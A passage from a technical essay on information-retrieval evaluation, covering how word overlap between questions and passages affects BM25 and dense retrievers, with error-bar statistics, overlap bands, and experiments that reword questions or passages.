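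For a score that is either right or wrong on each question, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of right results and *n* the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the interval on question-by-question differences when two systems answer the same questions. If their results have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the difference is:

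$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Suppose the invented benchmark has 1,000 questions, 200 of them in the low-overlap band, and the two retrievers' results have a correlation of 0.5 within each band.

| Questions | A | B | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band (800) | 90 | 80 | +10 | +7.5 to +12.5 |
| Low band (200) | 40 | 60 | −20 | −26.8 to −13.2 |
| Benchmark's mix, 80% high | 80 | 76 | +4 | +1.6 to +6.4 |
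| Intended use, 30% high | 55 | 66 | −11 | −15.8 to −6.2 |

Both overall results are statistically significant, but they favor different retrievers. A significance test on the benchmark's own average therefore can't detect that the benchmark has the wrong mix of questions. Reweighting also doubles the width of the interval, because 200 questions now carry 70% of the weight. A builder who knows the intended mix in advance can avoid the wider interval by collecting more low-overlap questions.

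Without pairing, the interval for the low band would be ±9.6 points instead of ±6.8. Pairing helps much more in some settings, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that it lets controlled comparisons of language models detect differences several times smaller. The gain depends on how often the two systems succeed and fail on the same questions, which may be less often for a word matcher and a dense retriever than for two similar language models. Guo and colleagues found that BM25 and their trained neural model ranked different sentences first for 64.75% of the questions in the Natural Questions test set.

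Bands with few questions often produce inconclusive results. *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval* (2026) combined word matching with a dense retriever to search records of past conversations. On 150 questions from a benchmark with heavy overlap, the combination ranked a correct result first 0.67 percentage points more often than BM25 did, with an interval from −2.67 to +4.00. The paper concludes that the advantage is large on another benchmark and negligible where BM25 is already strong. The result on these 150 questions is consistent with a negligible advantage, but also with a real advantage of three points, which so few questions cannot reliably detect.

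### Estimating the real mix

To estimate the real mix of overlap levels, a builder can take a random sample of logged questions, find the passages that answer them, and calculate overlap with the same formula and cut points. The builder should use several kinds of retriever to find those passages, or have people search freely. If BM25 alone proposed the candidates, the sample would show too much overlap, as in PolQA.

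The estimate can be rough. If 30 of 100 logged questions have high overlap, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. Across that range, B's lead shrinks from 13.7 points to 8.3, and the two retrievers don't tie until the share reaches 67%. A larger sample would be necessary only if the range included that tie point.

When two retrievers are close, the choice of weights can change which one wins. Klearman and colleagues compared embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere on 1,000 resampled test sets from NFCorpus, a medical dataset with 323 questions. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of them when every question counted equally and 63.3% when every topic counted equally. Neither figure is a clear win, which suggests that the weights decide this comparison. The same arithmetic applies when weighting overlap bands instead of topics.

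Reweighting can't make up for questions that the benchmark lacks, and a band with no questions can't be reweighted at all. In the same dataset, 26 topics account for 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the questions, or about four questions. Weighting those topics by their share of the documents would let those few questions determine about a sixth of the score.

### Natural Questions in five bands

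*Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering* (2022) is the clearest published example of banding on a Wikipedia benchmark. It describes a dense retriever, HLP, trained on pairs of linked Wikipedia passages. The paper splits the development questions of Natural Questions into five bands by the share of each question's tokens that occur in its passage, and reports top-20 accuracy for each band.

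Before HLP had trained on any questions, it beat BM25 on the full test set, by 70.2% to 62.9%. HLP did better than every other retriever in each overlap band except the highest, where more than 80% of the tokens matched and BM25 did better. BM25 would therefore have ranked first on a test set made up only of such questions.

The 80% cut-off applies only to this way of counting. The researchers used the tokenizer of the language model BERT, weighted every token equally, and did not mention removing stop words. Their formula gives an average overlap of 60.7% in Natural Questions, while Guo and colleagues, using different passages and tokens, got 37%. The paper gives the band scores only in a graph, so readers can't reweight them precisely. The result also concerns a 2022 retriever that had not been trained on questions and is weak by current standards. After training on Natural Questions, HLP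 scored 81.4% on the test set.

The same paper's results show why overlap bands are better evidence than comparisons between whole datasets. HLP beat BM25 by only 0.5 points in top-20 accuracy on TriviaQA, which the researchers attribute to that dataset's higher overlap, 62.8%. But HLP's lead was smaller on WebQuestions (4.1 points) than on Natural Questions (7.3 points), even though WebQuestions has the lowest overlap of the three, 57.5%. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with only 48.7% overlap, BM25 was slightly ahead at the top 20 and well behind at the top 100. HLP had trained only on Wikipedia, and biomedical abstracts have a very different vocabulary, so unfamiliar text may have hurt HLP more than low overlap hurt BM25.

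### MultiReQA: the same comparison across eight datasets

Guo and colleagues compare more datasets. In MultiReQA, a retriever has to rank the sentence with the answer first. BM25 searched each sentence together with its surrounding text, so the overlap column below includes that text too. For each dataset with training data, the neural model is a version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder trained further on that dataset's questions. For the three datasets without training data, the neural score is the average of five such models, each trained on one of the other datasets.

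| Dataset | Overlap | Own training data | BM25 | Neural model | Neural model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.9% | Yes | 25.3 | 38.0 | +12.7 |
| Relation Extraction | 41.0% | No | 64.0 | 59.9 | −4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 49.2% | Yes | 20.4 | 31.7 | +11.3 |
| BioASQ | 53.4% | No | 8.3 | 6.4 | −1.9 |
| SearchQA | 55.2% | Yes | 35.9 | 31.5 | −4.4 |
| SQuAD | 56.4% | Yes | 65.3 | 66.8 | +1.5 |
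| TriviaQA | 74.2% | Yes | 43.3 | 32.6 | −10.7 |
| TextbookQA | 82.5% | No | 8.5 | 6.6 | −1.9 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that neural models do best where overlap is low. Among the five datasets with training data, the rank correlation between overlap and the neural model's lead is −0.9. The correlation weakens to about −0.5 across all eight datasets, and it nearly vanishes, at −0.1, if overlap is measured against the answer sentence alone. SQuAD is the clearest exception, because the neural model won narrowly there even though SQuAD has the highest overlap with the answer sentence (43%).

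A comparison across eight datasets can't separate the effect of overlap from the effects of other differences between the datasets. TriviaQA and TextbookQA have surrounding texts of about 750 and 650 words, which inflates their overlap. Training data matters even more. On SQuAD, the neural model scored 66.8 after training on SQuAD, narrowly beating BM25, but 38.9 after training on TriviaQA, 26 points below BM25. The test questions, and therefore their overlap, were the same in both runs.

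The SQuAD test in MultiReQA also has far fewer candidates: 10,642 sentences, compared with the 21 million passages Karpukhin and colleagues searched when BM25 beat their retriever on SQuAD.

### The separation metric for re-rankers

Overlap with the right passage leaves out the competition. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, use a measure that includes it. For each question, they take the highest BM25 score of any right passage and subtract the highest BM25 score of any wrong one:

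$$D(q)=\max_{\text{right }p}\text{BM25}(q,p)-\max_{\text{wrong }p}\text{BM25}(q,p)$$

In the Varnholm example, the first wording gives 2.96 − 5.36 = −2.40 and the second gives 6.98 − 2.74 = +4.24. A negative value means some wrong passage matches the question's words better than any right passage does.

The experiment compared six re-rankers with a BM25 baseline on three datasets. Natural Questions has 3,759 questions with an average of 16 candidate passages each. LitQA2 has 124 questions about biomedical papers, with 145 candidates each. DRUID has 875 fact-checked claims with about four web passages each, two of them correct on average. Each system was scored by how often it ranked a correct passage first.

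The best re-ranker beat BM25 by 85% to 46% on Natural Questions, but only by 78% to 67% on LitQA2 and 73% to 66% on DRUID. On DRUID, a random pick would be right about half the time, which leaves less room for differences. Hagström and colleagues then split DRUID at a separation of −0.5:

| System | Below −0.5 (20% of claims) | At or above −0.5 (80%) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 10% | 83% | 68% |
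| BGE | 24% | 85% | 73% |
| Jina turbo | 13% | 83% | 69% |
| Jina base | 18% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 83% | 73% |
| BM25 | 0% | 83% | 66% |

In the upper band, the more compute-intensive models do about as well as BM25. In the lower band they do badly, even though they could in principle ignore shared words. BM25's top result is always wrong in this band, yet Cohere's re-ranker also put it first for 88% of the claims, and even GPT-4o did so for 72%.

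BM25 scores zero in the lower band by construction, because a negative separation means that BM25 ranks a wrong passage first. Giving that band more weight would improve every re-ranker's results relative to BM25, regardless of why BM25 failed. The bands are still useful for comparing the re-rankers with each other. Hagström and colleagues also calculated the separation with Jaccard similarity, which avoids the problem.

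Wording may not be the only reason the re-rankers failed in the lower band. The researchers read examples with low separation and found that many of the right passages made little sense without the rest of the page. Adding the page title to each passage raised Cohere's score on Natural Questions from 65% to 77%, but BM25's only from 46% to 50%. On DRUID, adding a short instruction and the name of the person who made the claim raised GPT-4o's score from 73% to 83%. DRUID's builders had also used Cohere's re-ranker to select its passages, so the wrong passages are ones it had already ranked highly. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better in the lower band.

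LitQA2's questions are multiple-choice, and the example that Hagström and colleagues print includes the answer options in the question. A question in that form contains the words of its answer, so it helps BM25 more than a user's question would.

### Checking a retriever's results for copied words

Sharon and Hope reverse the usual check by measuring the overlap of what a retriever returns. Their benchmark, RATIO, gives a retriever a sentence from a scientific paper, and the retriever has to find another sentence that stands in a particular relation to it. In one of the three tasks, it has to find a more concrete instance of a general statement. The right answer, one of 404,371 candidates, is a sentence that followed the original in its paper.

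One study calculated the average Jaccard similarity between each query and the retriever's top results, and compared it with the similarity between the query and the right answer. If the results share far more words with the query than the right answer does, the retriever is probably choosing sentences for their wording.

Training a dense retriever on these tasks lowered the word overlap between its results and the query in all 24 comparisons, which covered three tasks, two versions of the test set, and the top 1, 3, 5 and 10 results. On the task about concrete instances, the trained retriever's top ten results overlapped less with the query than the right answer did, by 0.010 on the first version and 0.019 on the second. Training raised its mean reciprocal rank on the second version from 26.7% to 46.7%. Sharon and Hope conclude that word matching can't explain the improvement.

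The conclusion is reasonable, but the 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because the top 1 is part of the top 10 and one version of the test set is a filtered selection from the other. Low overlap is meaningful only alongside a rise in accuracy, as here, because a retriever that returned random sentences would also have almost none. The check can show that a retriever relies on shared words, but unlike banding, it can't show whether a different retriever would win on a benchmark with a different mix of questions.

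### Test questions that repeat training questions

Differences between overlap bands can come from other properties that vary with overlap. The best-measured example is test questions that repeat training questions. Lewis and colleagues identified these by showing annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each test question. Two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample that both checked.

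Mao and colleagues used these annotations to split the top-100 accuracy of BM25 and DPR on Natural Questions:

| Test questions | BM25 | DPR | DPR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a training question | 81.2 | 93.2 | 12.0 |
| New question, answer occurs in training data | 85.1 | 89.5 | 4.4 |
| Neither occurs in training data | 70.6 | 76.8 | 6.2 |
| All | 78.8 | 86.1 | 7.3 |

DPR's lead is about twice as large on repeated questions as on questions where neither part is familiar. It still leads on the latter, so repetition increased its lead but did not change which retriever won.

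BM25 doesn't learn from training questions, yet its accuracy is 10.6 points lower on the unfamiliar questions than on the repeated ones, so the unfamiliar questions must be harder for some other reason. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers such as countries, whole numbers and public figures to be rarer among them, and answer-string match is most likely to accept those answers by accident. DPR's accuracy drops by 16.4 points, and only the 5.8 points beyond BM25's drop suggest an advantage from training.

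The effect of repeating training questions could be mistaken for an effect of overlap if the repeated questions cluster in one overlap band. If many low-overlap questions had a paraphrase in the training data, DPR would do well on them from memory and appear to handle unfamiliar wording well. Mao and colleagues didn't break down their three groups by question–page overlap, but a builder with the annotations can do so in minutes.

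### Length, question type, popularity and article reuse

Question length affects both the overlap and the scores. A question with three content words can have an overlap of only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so short questions cluster in the extreme bands and long ones in the middle. Longer questions also give BM25 more words to match. In the data Mao and colleagues used, TriviaQA questions average 20.2 tokens and Natural Questions 12.5, which may partly explain BM25's better results on TriviaQA.

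Question type can matter as much as overlap. On Natural Questions, DPR's lead over BM25 in top-100 accuracy is 13.8 points on "when" questions, 5.9 on "who" questions and 1.7 on "which" questions. If one overlap band has many more "when" questions than another, its scores will differ partly for that reason.

Popular subjects have long pages, many mentions elsewhere and well-known names, so questions about them may have high overlap and also be easy for every retriever. A benchmark builder can use the number of links to a page, or its views, as a rough measure of popularity and compare it across overlap bands.

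Asking several questions about the same article makes the confidence intervals too narrow, because a system tends to get questions about one page right or wrong together. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the covariance between questions about the same text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Miller says SQuAD, which has few articles, also needs the correction. An overlap band can have this problem even if the whole benchmark doesn't, for example if most of the band's questions come from a handful of pages.

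Labelling mistakes also concentrate in low-overlap bands. In NFCorpus, Klearman and colleagues found queries such as "Arkansas" whose labelled documents report research done there but never mention the place. No retriever could find those documents from their text. Checking 50 questions from the lowest band by hand would show how common such cases are.

To check several of these explanations at once, a researcher can fit a regression that predicts the difference between two retrievers' results on each question:

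$$s_{A,i}-s_{B,i}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{overlap}_i+\beta_2\,\text{length}_i+\beta_3\,\text{repeated}_i+\dots$$

In the invented example, A's lead rises from −20 points in the low band to +10 in the high band, so *β*<sub>1</sub> is 30 points if overlap is the only predictor and is coded as 0 or 1. If adding length as a predictor reduced *β*<sub>1</sub> to 5 points, length would account for most of the apparent effect of overlap. The standard errors should again allow for questions that share a page.

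### Why the bands don't show a cause

A regression can control only for measured properties. Question wordings were not assigned at random, so high-overlap questions may differ from low-overlap ones in unmeasured ways, such as how much the person asking already knew. The overlap quartiles in *FormBench* have the same limitation, as does every other analysis that compares different questions.

A company that wants to predict which retriever will work better for its users can rely on reweighted bands if the benchmark's questions resemble its users' questions within each band. It doesn't need to know whether the words themselves or something else about those questions made A better at them.

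It does matter to a benchmark builder who plans to reword questions. If A wins the high-overlap band because its questions concern famous subjects, rewording them would lower their overlap but leave A's lead largely intact. A builder relying on the band scores would have expected a large change. To measure the effect of wording, the builder has to score the same question in two wordings with the same supporting passage.

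## Rewording questions to isolate the effect

BM25 ranks the right passage first for only one of the two versions of the Varnholm question. The versions differ only in wording, so the wording must be the reason. Paired rewording makes the same comparison across a whole benchmark by adding a second version of each question that shares fewer words with its page.

### TREC-9's 193 variants

NIST ran an early version of this experiment in 2000. Its assessors took 54 of the TREC-9 questions and wrote 193 new versions of them, one to seven per question. NIST wanted the new versions to keep the original meaning and sound natural, and did not show the assessors the answers. For "Who was Jane Goodall?" they wrote "What is Jane Goodall famous for?", "Why is Jane Goodall famous?" and two others.

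Diekema, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Question Answering*, analyzed how the variants affected Syracuse University's system. On 25 of the 54 sets, every wording got the same score, mostly because the system failed on all of them. Scores varied in the other 29 sets. In 12 of these, the variation came entirely from question words that appeared in one version but not another, and in 7 more it came partly from such words. In 14 sets, the system misidentified the kind of answer some versions called for or failed to identify it at all. In 7 sets, the assessors marked the same answer right for one wording and wrong for another.

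The wording of a question clearly affected this system, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from retrieval. NIST set out to vary the phrasing, not to lower word overlap, and the scores are for a whole question-answering system.

Some variants also changed the meaning of the original question. NIST's *TREC-9 QA Data* (2002) describes the variants as semantically identical to the originals, but NIST's slides list several that weren't. "What is Dick Clark's birthday?" calls for a day and a month, while "When was Dick Clark born?" calls for a year too. Some variants had no answer in the collection.

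NIST gave two reasons why some systems' results were stable across the variants. Some systems converted every phrasing to a common form, and others stored their answer to one question and reused it for similar ones. A system that reuses answers would pass a test of paired wordings even if it handled new wordings poorly, so an evaluator should submit each wording to a system that has not processed the other.

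### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of questions and fix their supporting passages.
2. Reword each question so that it shares fewer words with its passage. Keep the original.
3. Measure the new overlap with the same formula, against the supporting passage and against a competing one.
4. Check that the new version means the same and that the passage still answers it. If it fails, drop both versions.
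5. Score every retriever on both versions, with the same collection and the same labels.
6. Compare how much of its score each retriever keeps.

The share that retriever *r* keeps is its score on the reworded questions divided by its score on the originals:

$$K_r=\frac{S_r(\text{reworded})}{S_r(\text{original})}$$

If rewording spoils one question in ten equally for every retriever, it multiplies each *K*, the share of its score a retriever keeps, by about 0.9, and the ratio of two retrievers' shares stays the same. A raw score after rewording still includes the loss from spoiled questions. Losses in points are also worth reporting, because a strong retriever can lose more points than a weak one while keeping the same share.

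### FormBench: 1,500 questions at four levels of overlap

*FormBench*, from October 2026, has the fullest recent experiment of this kind. Its collection has about 994,000 patent passages, and the misleading passages come from the same area of chemistry as the right one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the questions from the passages. GPT-4o, a model from another family, then rewrote 1,500 test questions over up to three rounds. This gave four versions of each question: the original, a single rewrite, and versions rewritten until the IDF-weighted overlap fell to at most 75% and at most 50% of its original value.

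Rewording the questions lowered their average IDF-weighted overlap with the source passage from 0.687 to 0.264, and with the hard negative from 0.282 to 0.127. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 0.405 to 0.137.

The table gives nDCG@10. "Tuned" models had extra training on 44,413 questions from the benchmark's own training set.

| Retriever | Original | One rewrite | Overlap ≤ 75% | Overlap ≤ 50% | Share kept |
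|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.3765 | 0.2937 | 0.1348 | 0.0853 | 23% |
| Qwen3, tuned | 0.4149 | 0.3721 | 0.2665 | 0.2161 | 52% |
| GTE-large, tuned | 0.3691 | 0.3380 | 0.2570 | 0.2107 | 57% |
| Nomic, tuned | 0.3803 | 0.3498 | 0.2414 | 0.1933 | 51% |
| Qwen3 | 0.2381 | 0.2203 | 0.1550 | 0.1229 | 52% |
| GTE-large | 0.2109 | 0.1918 | 0.1436 | 0.1166 | 55% |
| Nomic | 0.1533 | 0.1424 | 0.0963 | 0.0734 | 48% |
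| OpenAI-3-large | 0.0089 | 0.0091 | 0.0065 | 0.0060 | 67% |

BM25 drops from third place to sixth. The tuned Qwen3 model beats it at every level of rewording, scoring 1.10, 1.27, 1.98 and then 2.53 times as high. Its lead in points grows from 0.038 to 0.078 and then 0.132, but stays almost the same (0.131) at the last level. The ratio still rises there because both scores keep falling.

The comparison with the untuned Qwen3 model is more useful to someone choosing a retriever. BM25 beats Qwen3 by 0.138 on the original questions, which would lead most people to choose BM25. By the third level of rewording, Qwen3 is ahead, 0.1550 to 0.1348. Because the facts asked for, the collection and the labels stay the same, this is stronger evidence of a reversal than grouping questions into overlap bands, which can only suggest one.

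BM25 also does better on original questions with more word overlap, scoring 0.192 on the lowest quartile and 0.508 on the highest. But it scores 0.0853 on the reworded questions, less than half its score on the lowest quartile. The reworded questions may have even less overlap than the originals in that quartile, or they may have lost something besides shared words. The average overlap in each quartile would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

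### Why every model lost

All six neural models with a respectable starting score lost between 43% and 52% of it. *FormBench* attributes this shared loss to the rewritten questions, and BM25's further loss to its reliance on exact words. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet independently checked whether the rewritten questions keep their meaning.

Two extreme assumptions bound the effect of the missing words. If the tuned Qwen3 model lost 48% of its score only because rewording removed information, the same loss of information should have cut BM25's score by 48% too, to 0.196. BM25 scored 0.085, so the further drop of 0.111 comes from its reliance on exact words. If rewording removed no information, the missing words account for the full drop in both scores, 0.291 for BM25 and 0.199 for the dense model. Under either assumption, the missing words hurt BM25 more than the dense model.

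This reasoning assumes that lost information hurts both retrievers proportionally, which may not be true. A rewriter told to lower IDF-weighted overlap can do so with the fewest changes by replacing the rarest word, and in a patent that word often identifies the passage. One *FormBench* question asks what "carboxylate chain length range" protects magnesium alloys in automotive coolant. A rewording such as "What size of organic-acid salt protects light-metal engine parts?" (an invented example) has much less overlap, but it also covers sulfonates and aluminium. Other passages may then answer it too, and the question would not contain enough information for a retriever to pick the labelled one.

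The benchmark's builders already have a suitable check. When they made the original questions, they showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each question with three passages in shuffled order and kept the question only if the model picked the source. In a separate test on 1,000 original questions, GPT-4o ranked the source first of three 92.6% of the time, and a domain expert did so for 78.6% of a 200-question sample. Repeating these tests on the reworded questions would show how far the figures fall. GPT-4o should not be the judge this time, since it wrote the rewordings. Some doubt would remain even if the questions passed, because a vague question may single out its source among three passages but not among 994,000.

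The tuned models were trained on questions in Claude's style, so GPT-4o's unfamiliar style could also have lowered their scores. But they kept 51–57% of their scores, against 48–55% for the same models without tuning, so the new style did not visibly hurt their performance.

OpenAI's model kept the largest share of its score, 67%, but that is almost no evidence of how much it relies on shared words, because its score was near zero from the start. Its nDCG@10 fell from 0.0089 to 0.0060, which on 1,500 questions is equivalent to going from 13 perfect results to 9. The researchers conclude only that word overlap doesn't explain the model's failure on this collection, and lowering the overlap indeed didn't raise the score. To measure how much the model depends on shared words, they could run the four versions on their second collection, where the wrong passages are random and the same model scores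 0.213, high enough for a drop to be meaningful.

### Adding words as well as removing them

In their work on Arabic poetry, Zouak and colleagues edited questions both to remove and to add wording shared with the poems. To remove it, one of them reworded by hand the quoted words in 79 questions that each shared at least three consecutive words with their poem. The rewriter kept proper names and what each question asked for, and the average question length rose only from 10.9 to 11.3 words.

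| Recall@5 | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | gte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted words kept | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.785 |
| Quoted words rewritten | 0.646 | 0.671 | 0.405 |
| Share kept | 65% | 78% | 52% |

After the questions were reworded, BM25 went from a clear lead to a tie with the strongest dense retriever, and the 16.5-point difference between their losses is statistically significant. But gte, also a dense retriever, had the largest loss of the ten systems and BM25 the second-largest, so dense retrievers are not reliably robust to rewording. The best reason to trust these figures is that the questions were reworded by someone who knew what each one was asking for, whereas *FormBench*'s rewriter was aiming for a target level of overlap. Keeping the proper names probably made BM25's loss smaller.

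To add wording, Zouak and colleagues appended half a verse from the poem to the 164 questions without such a quotation. BM25 gained 37.8 points, reaching a perfect 1.000, wherever in the poem the half-verse came from. Qwen3-Embedding-8B gained 23.2 points from an opening half-verse, 20.7 from a middle one and 12.8 from a closing one. BM25 could not score higher, so the gap between the two gains is, if anything, an underestimate. This half of the experiment is weaker evidence about wording because half a verse adds information about which poem the person wants, rather than only rewording the question.

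The direction of the edits is clear in both of these studies, but BM25 stayed ahead of dense retrieval after paraphrasing in the company-document tests of *BM25 Wins at Scale*.

### Changing the passage instead of the question

An evaluator can also leave the question alone and change the passage, which removes the risk of spoiling the question. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differ in one property and tested which document in each pair a retriever scores higher.

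They started from Re-DocRED, a dataset of facts that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject to an answer, as in "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich", and a template turns it into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"). They used only facts where a single sentence of the article contains both the subject and the answer. Each test has 250 questions, with one pair of documents per question. If *d* is the difference between the two documents' scores for a question, the paired *t* statistic is

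$$t=\frac{\text{mean}(d)}{\text{SD}(d)/\sqrt{250}}$$

and a value beyond ±1.97 is significant at the 5% level.

The test of literal matching relies on subjects that have more than one name. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one document begins "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun", and both give the same date of birth. On average, all six dense retrievers scored the document with the question's spelling higher, with *t* between 13.3 and 17.2. Dividing by √250 converts these to effect sizes, so the average score gap was about 0.8 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the gaps. This is a large and consistent difference, but the test doesn't measure how many places a document with the other name would fall in a real ranking.

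The shorter name also makes the document slightly shorter, and the same paper finds that dense retrievers favour short documents. But brevity can't explain the reverse test, in which the question used the longest name. The retrievers then preferred the document with the longest name, and *t* was higher still, between 19.2 and 21.9. Fayyaz and colleagues warn that a long name gives the retriever several matching tokens, which can act like repetition. Brevity favours the short name and the extra matching tokens favour the long one, but the retrievers preferred the matching name in both tests.

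Other comparisons in the same set are less useful. Some hold the document fixed and change the question, but a retriever never ranks questions against each other, so a difference there doesn't affect results.

The paper also tested whether retrievers respond to the answer itself. One document opened with a sentence containing both the subject and the answer, and the other with a sentence mentioning only the subject. Five of the six retrievers preferred the first. Contriever without supervised training preferred the second, and the other five often had a weaker preference for the answer than for a short text or a matching name.

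A final test combined several of these preferences. The wrong document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject without giving the answer. The right document had the answer sentence in the middle of eight sentences about something else. The six dense retrievers chose the right document in 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. ColBERT v2, which stores a vector for every word, did so in 7.6%, and the larger and newer ReasonIR-8B in 8.0%. These low scores result from repetition, position and length together. Both documents contain the exact name from the question, so the test provides little evidence about literal matching by itself.

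Fayyaz and colleagues show that dense retrievers rely on shared words, at least the models from 2021 to 2023 that make up most of the list. They didn't test BM25, so their results can't show whether dense retrievers rely on shared words less than BM25 does. The reliance they found makes it less likely that the common loss in *FormBench* came entirely from lost information, since a retriever that favors matching words would be expected to suffer at least part of that loss.

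### Neutral rewordings

Rewording a question can lower the score for reasons unrelated to overlap, such as clumsy phrasing. Scoring a neutral rewording, which changes the sentence but keeps the shared words, measures that drop separately.

*QO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about dated events, reworded 90 questions using GPT-5.5, which had to change the sentence structure substantially and copy every date, event name, role and stock ticker exactly. An automatic check confirmed the copying, and a person screened the results. Recall rose by 0.7 points for one system and 2.7 for another, both within the variation between runs. With 90 questions, a drop in recall of a few points could still go unnoticed.

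In *FormBench*, the single rewrite with no overlap target comes closest to a neutral version. It lowered the scores of the six stronger neural models by 7–10% and BM25's score by 22%. But the rewriter was free to change the shared words, so part of the drop comes from reduced overlap. A second set of GPT-4o rewrites that had to keep every technical term would have separated the effect of rewording from the effect of overlap.

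Shuffling the words is an even simpler control because it leaves overlap unchanged. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, tested it as one of ten automatic changes to 243 search queries. On one of their two datasets, shuffling lowered nDCG@10 by less than 0.01 on average across seven ranking models. Reducing natural phrasing to bare keywords hurt transformer-based models more than word-matching models. A rewriter that also makes questions terser would therefore make neural models look more dependent on shared words than they are.

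A third control rewords both the queries and the documents. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) applied a fixed list of substitutions to legal queries and, in one version of the test, to the stored documents as well. The system found the right passage in its top ten for 191 of 194 cases (98.5%) when both were reworded, but for 154 (79.4%) when only the query was. Both runs used the same new words, so the 37 lost cases come from the mismatch between query and document rather than from anything odd about the new words. The substitutions were mild, and only 194 of 299 cases could be reworded safely. An evaluator who drops the other cases should report how many there were, because questions that resist rewording are likely to be full of names and technical terms, which BM25 handles well.

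### Checking that the meaning survives

Rewriting models make unrequested changes. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) describes a rewriter that turned "How does 'taking over payments' work?", a question about personal finance, into one about e-commerce platforms. In the same study, a dense retriever did worse on 225 of 648 rewritten financial questions and better on 122. At least one word had changed in about 96% of both groups, so counting changed words doesn't measure how far a rewording goes. The two groups differed in whether the new words moved towards the collection's vocabulary or away from it, which is why the procedure measures overlap with the passage rather than with the original question.

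Rewording the questions with a second model as well guards against mistaking the first model's habits for an effect of overlap. If two rewriters bring the questions to the same overlap but the retrievers keep very different shares of their scores, something other than overlap must cause the difference. Zouak and colleagues did something similar by using both rewordings written by hand and a set produced by a language model. A second researcher checked the model's set, and the 55 valid rewordings led to the same conclusion as those written by hand.

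Penha and colleagues checked their generated queries by hand and accepted every shuffled query, but only 35% to 63% of the automatic paraphrases. Their paraphrasing methods, such as swapping in a dictionary synonym, are crude by current standards. But their judgments were generous, since they list "sustainable medical equipment" as a valid version of "durable medical equipment", which is a fixed term in American health insurance. Even among queries that crowd workers wrote for the same described need, 43% of the differences that Penha and colleagues labelled changed the meaning.

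The people who check whether a reworded question keeps its meaning should not know how strongly it was reworded. *SPENCE* (2026), which tests systems that translate questions into database queries, took 100 questions with three paraphrases each, from mild to extreme. Annotators labelled each pair of original and paraphrase as equivalent, partially equivalent or not equivalent, without seeing the level of rewording. If the share of equivalent pairs falls as the rewording gets stronger, some of the drop in scores is due to lost meaning.

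Some disagreement between ratings is normal even when the text hasn't changed, so a benchmark builder needs a baseline to interpret an agreement figure. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), people rated how similar two sentences were on a scale from 0 to 5, before and after a language model paraphrased them. The two ratings were within one point of each other for 88% of pairs. The ratings of the original sentences were within one point of the dataset's official scores for only 82%, so paraphrasing moved the ratings no more than a change of raters did.

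A reworded question can stay very similar to the original but lose the one detail that points to its page, so general similarity is still too loose a standard for retrieval. A stricter check is to give an annotator the reworded question and the supporting passage, ask for the answer, and compare it with the original answer. The annotator should also check the top few passages retrieved for the new wording, since a vaguer question may have several right answers with only one labeled correct. If 90 of 100 sampled rewordings passed, the true pass rate would be between about 83% and 94%. That is precise enough to distinguish a few spoiled questions from the 48% that would have to be spoiled if lost information explained all of *FormBench*'s common loss.

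## Machine-written questions that copy their source

Most new retrieval benchmarks have a language model read a passage and write a question that the passage answers. The model sees the passage as it writes, as SQuAD's annotators did, but it can write thousands of questions in a few hours. *FormBench* got its questions this way, and BM25's score fell by 77% after its questions were reworded.

### Why the wording carries over

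*mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of benchmarks on maternal and newborn health, follows a typical procedure. Its builders had no search logs, so they sampled 4,540 passages from their medical sources and gave each one to a Qwen model. They told the model to keep a passage only if a clinician could answer a specific question from it alone, and then to write that question.

This prompt leads the model to copy words from the passage. A specific question has to name the drug, the dose or the group of patients, and the passage's term is the safest choice because a synonym might mean something slightly different. Numbers can hardly be paraphrased. The question also has to make sense to someone without the passage, so the model replaces "she" and "the treatment" with full names. The builders disclose that the source's wording affects the questions but don't correct for it.

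Generated questions also tend to be long, which gives BM25 more words to match. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 generated questions about a Warsaw university faculty with 322 that students supplied. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' averaged 6.8. A student might write only "Timetable?", while a generated question might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

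### The Wikipedia task in NanoMMTEB-v2

NanoMMTEB-v2 is a set of small retrieval tasks, and one of them consists of machine-written questions about Wikipedia passages in many languages. It has 200 questions and 10,000 passages, with exactly one right passage per question. hakari-bench's *NanoMMTEB-v2 / wikipedia_multilingual* reports these scores:

| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Right passage in top 10 | Right passage in top 100 |
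|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.9425 | 97.0% | 98.5% |
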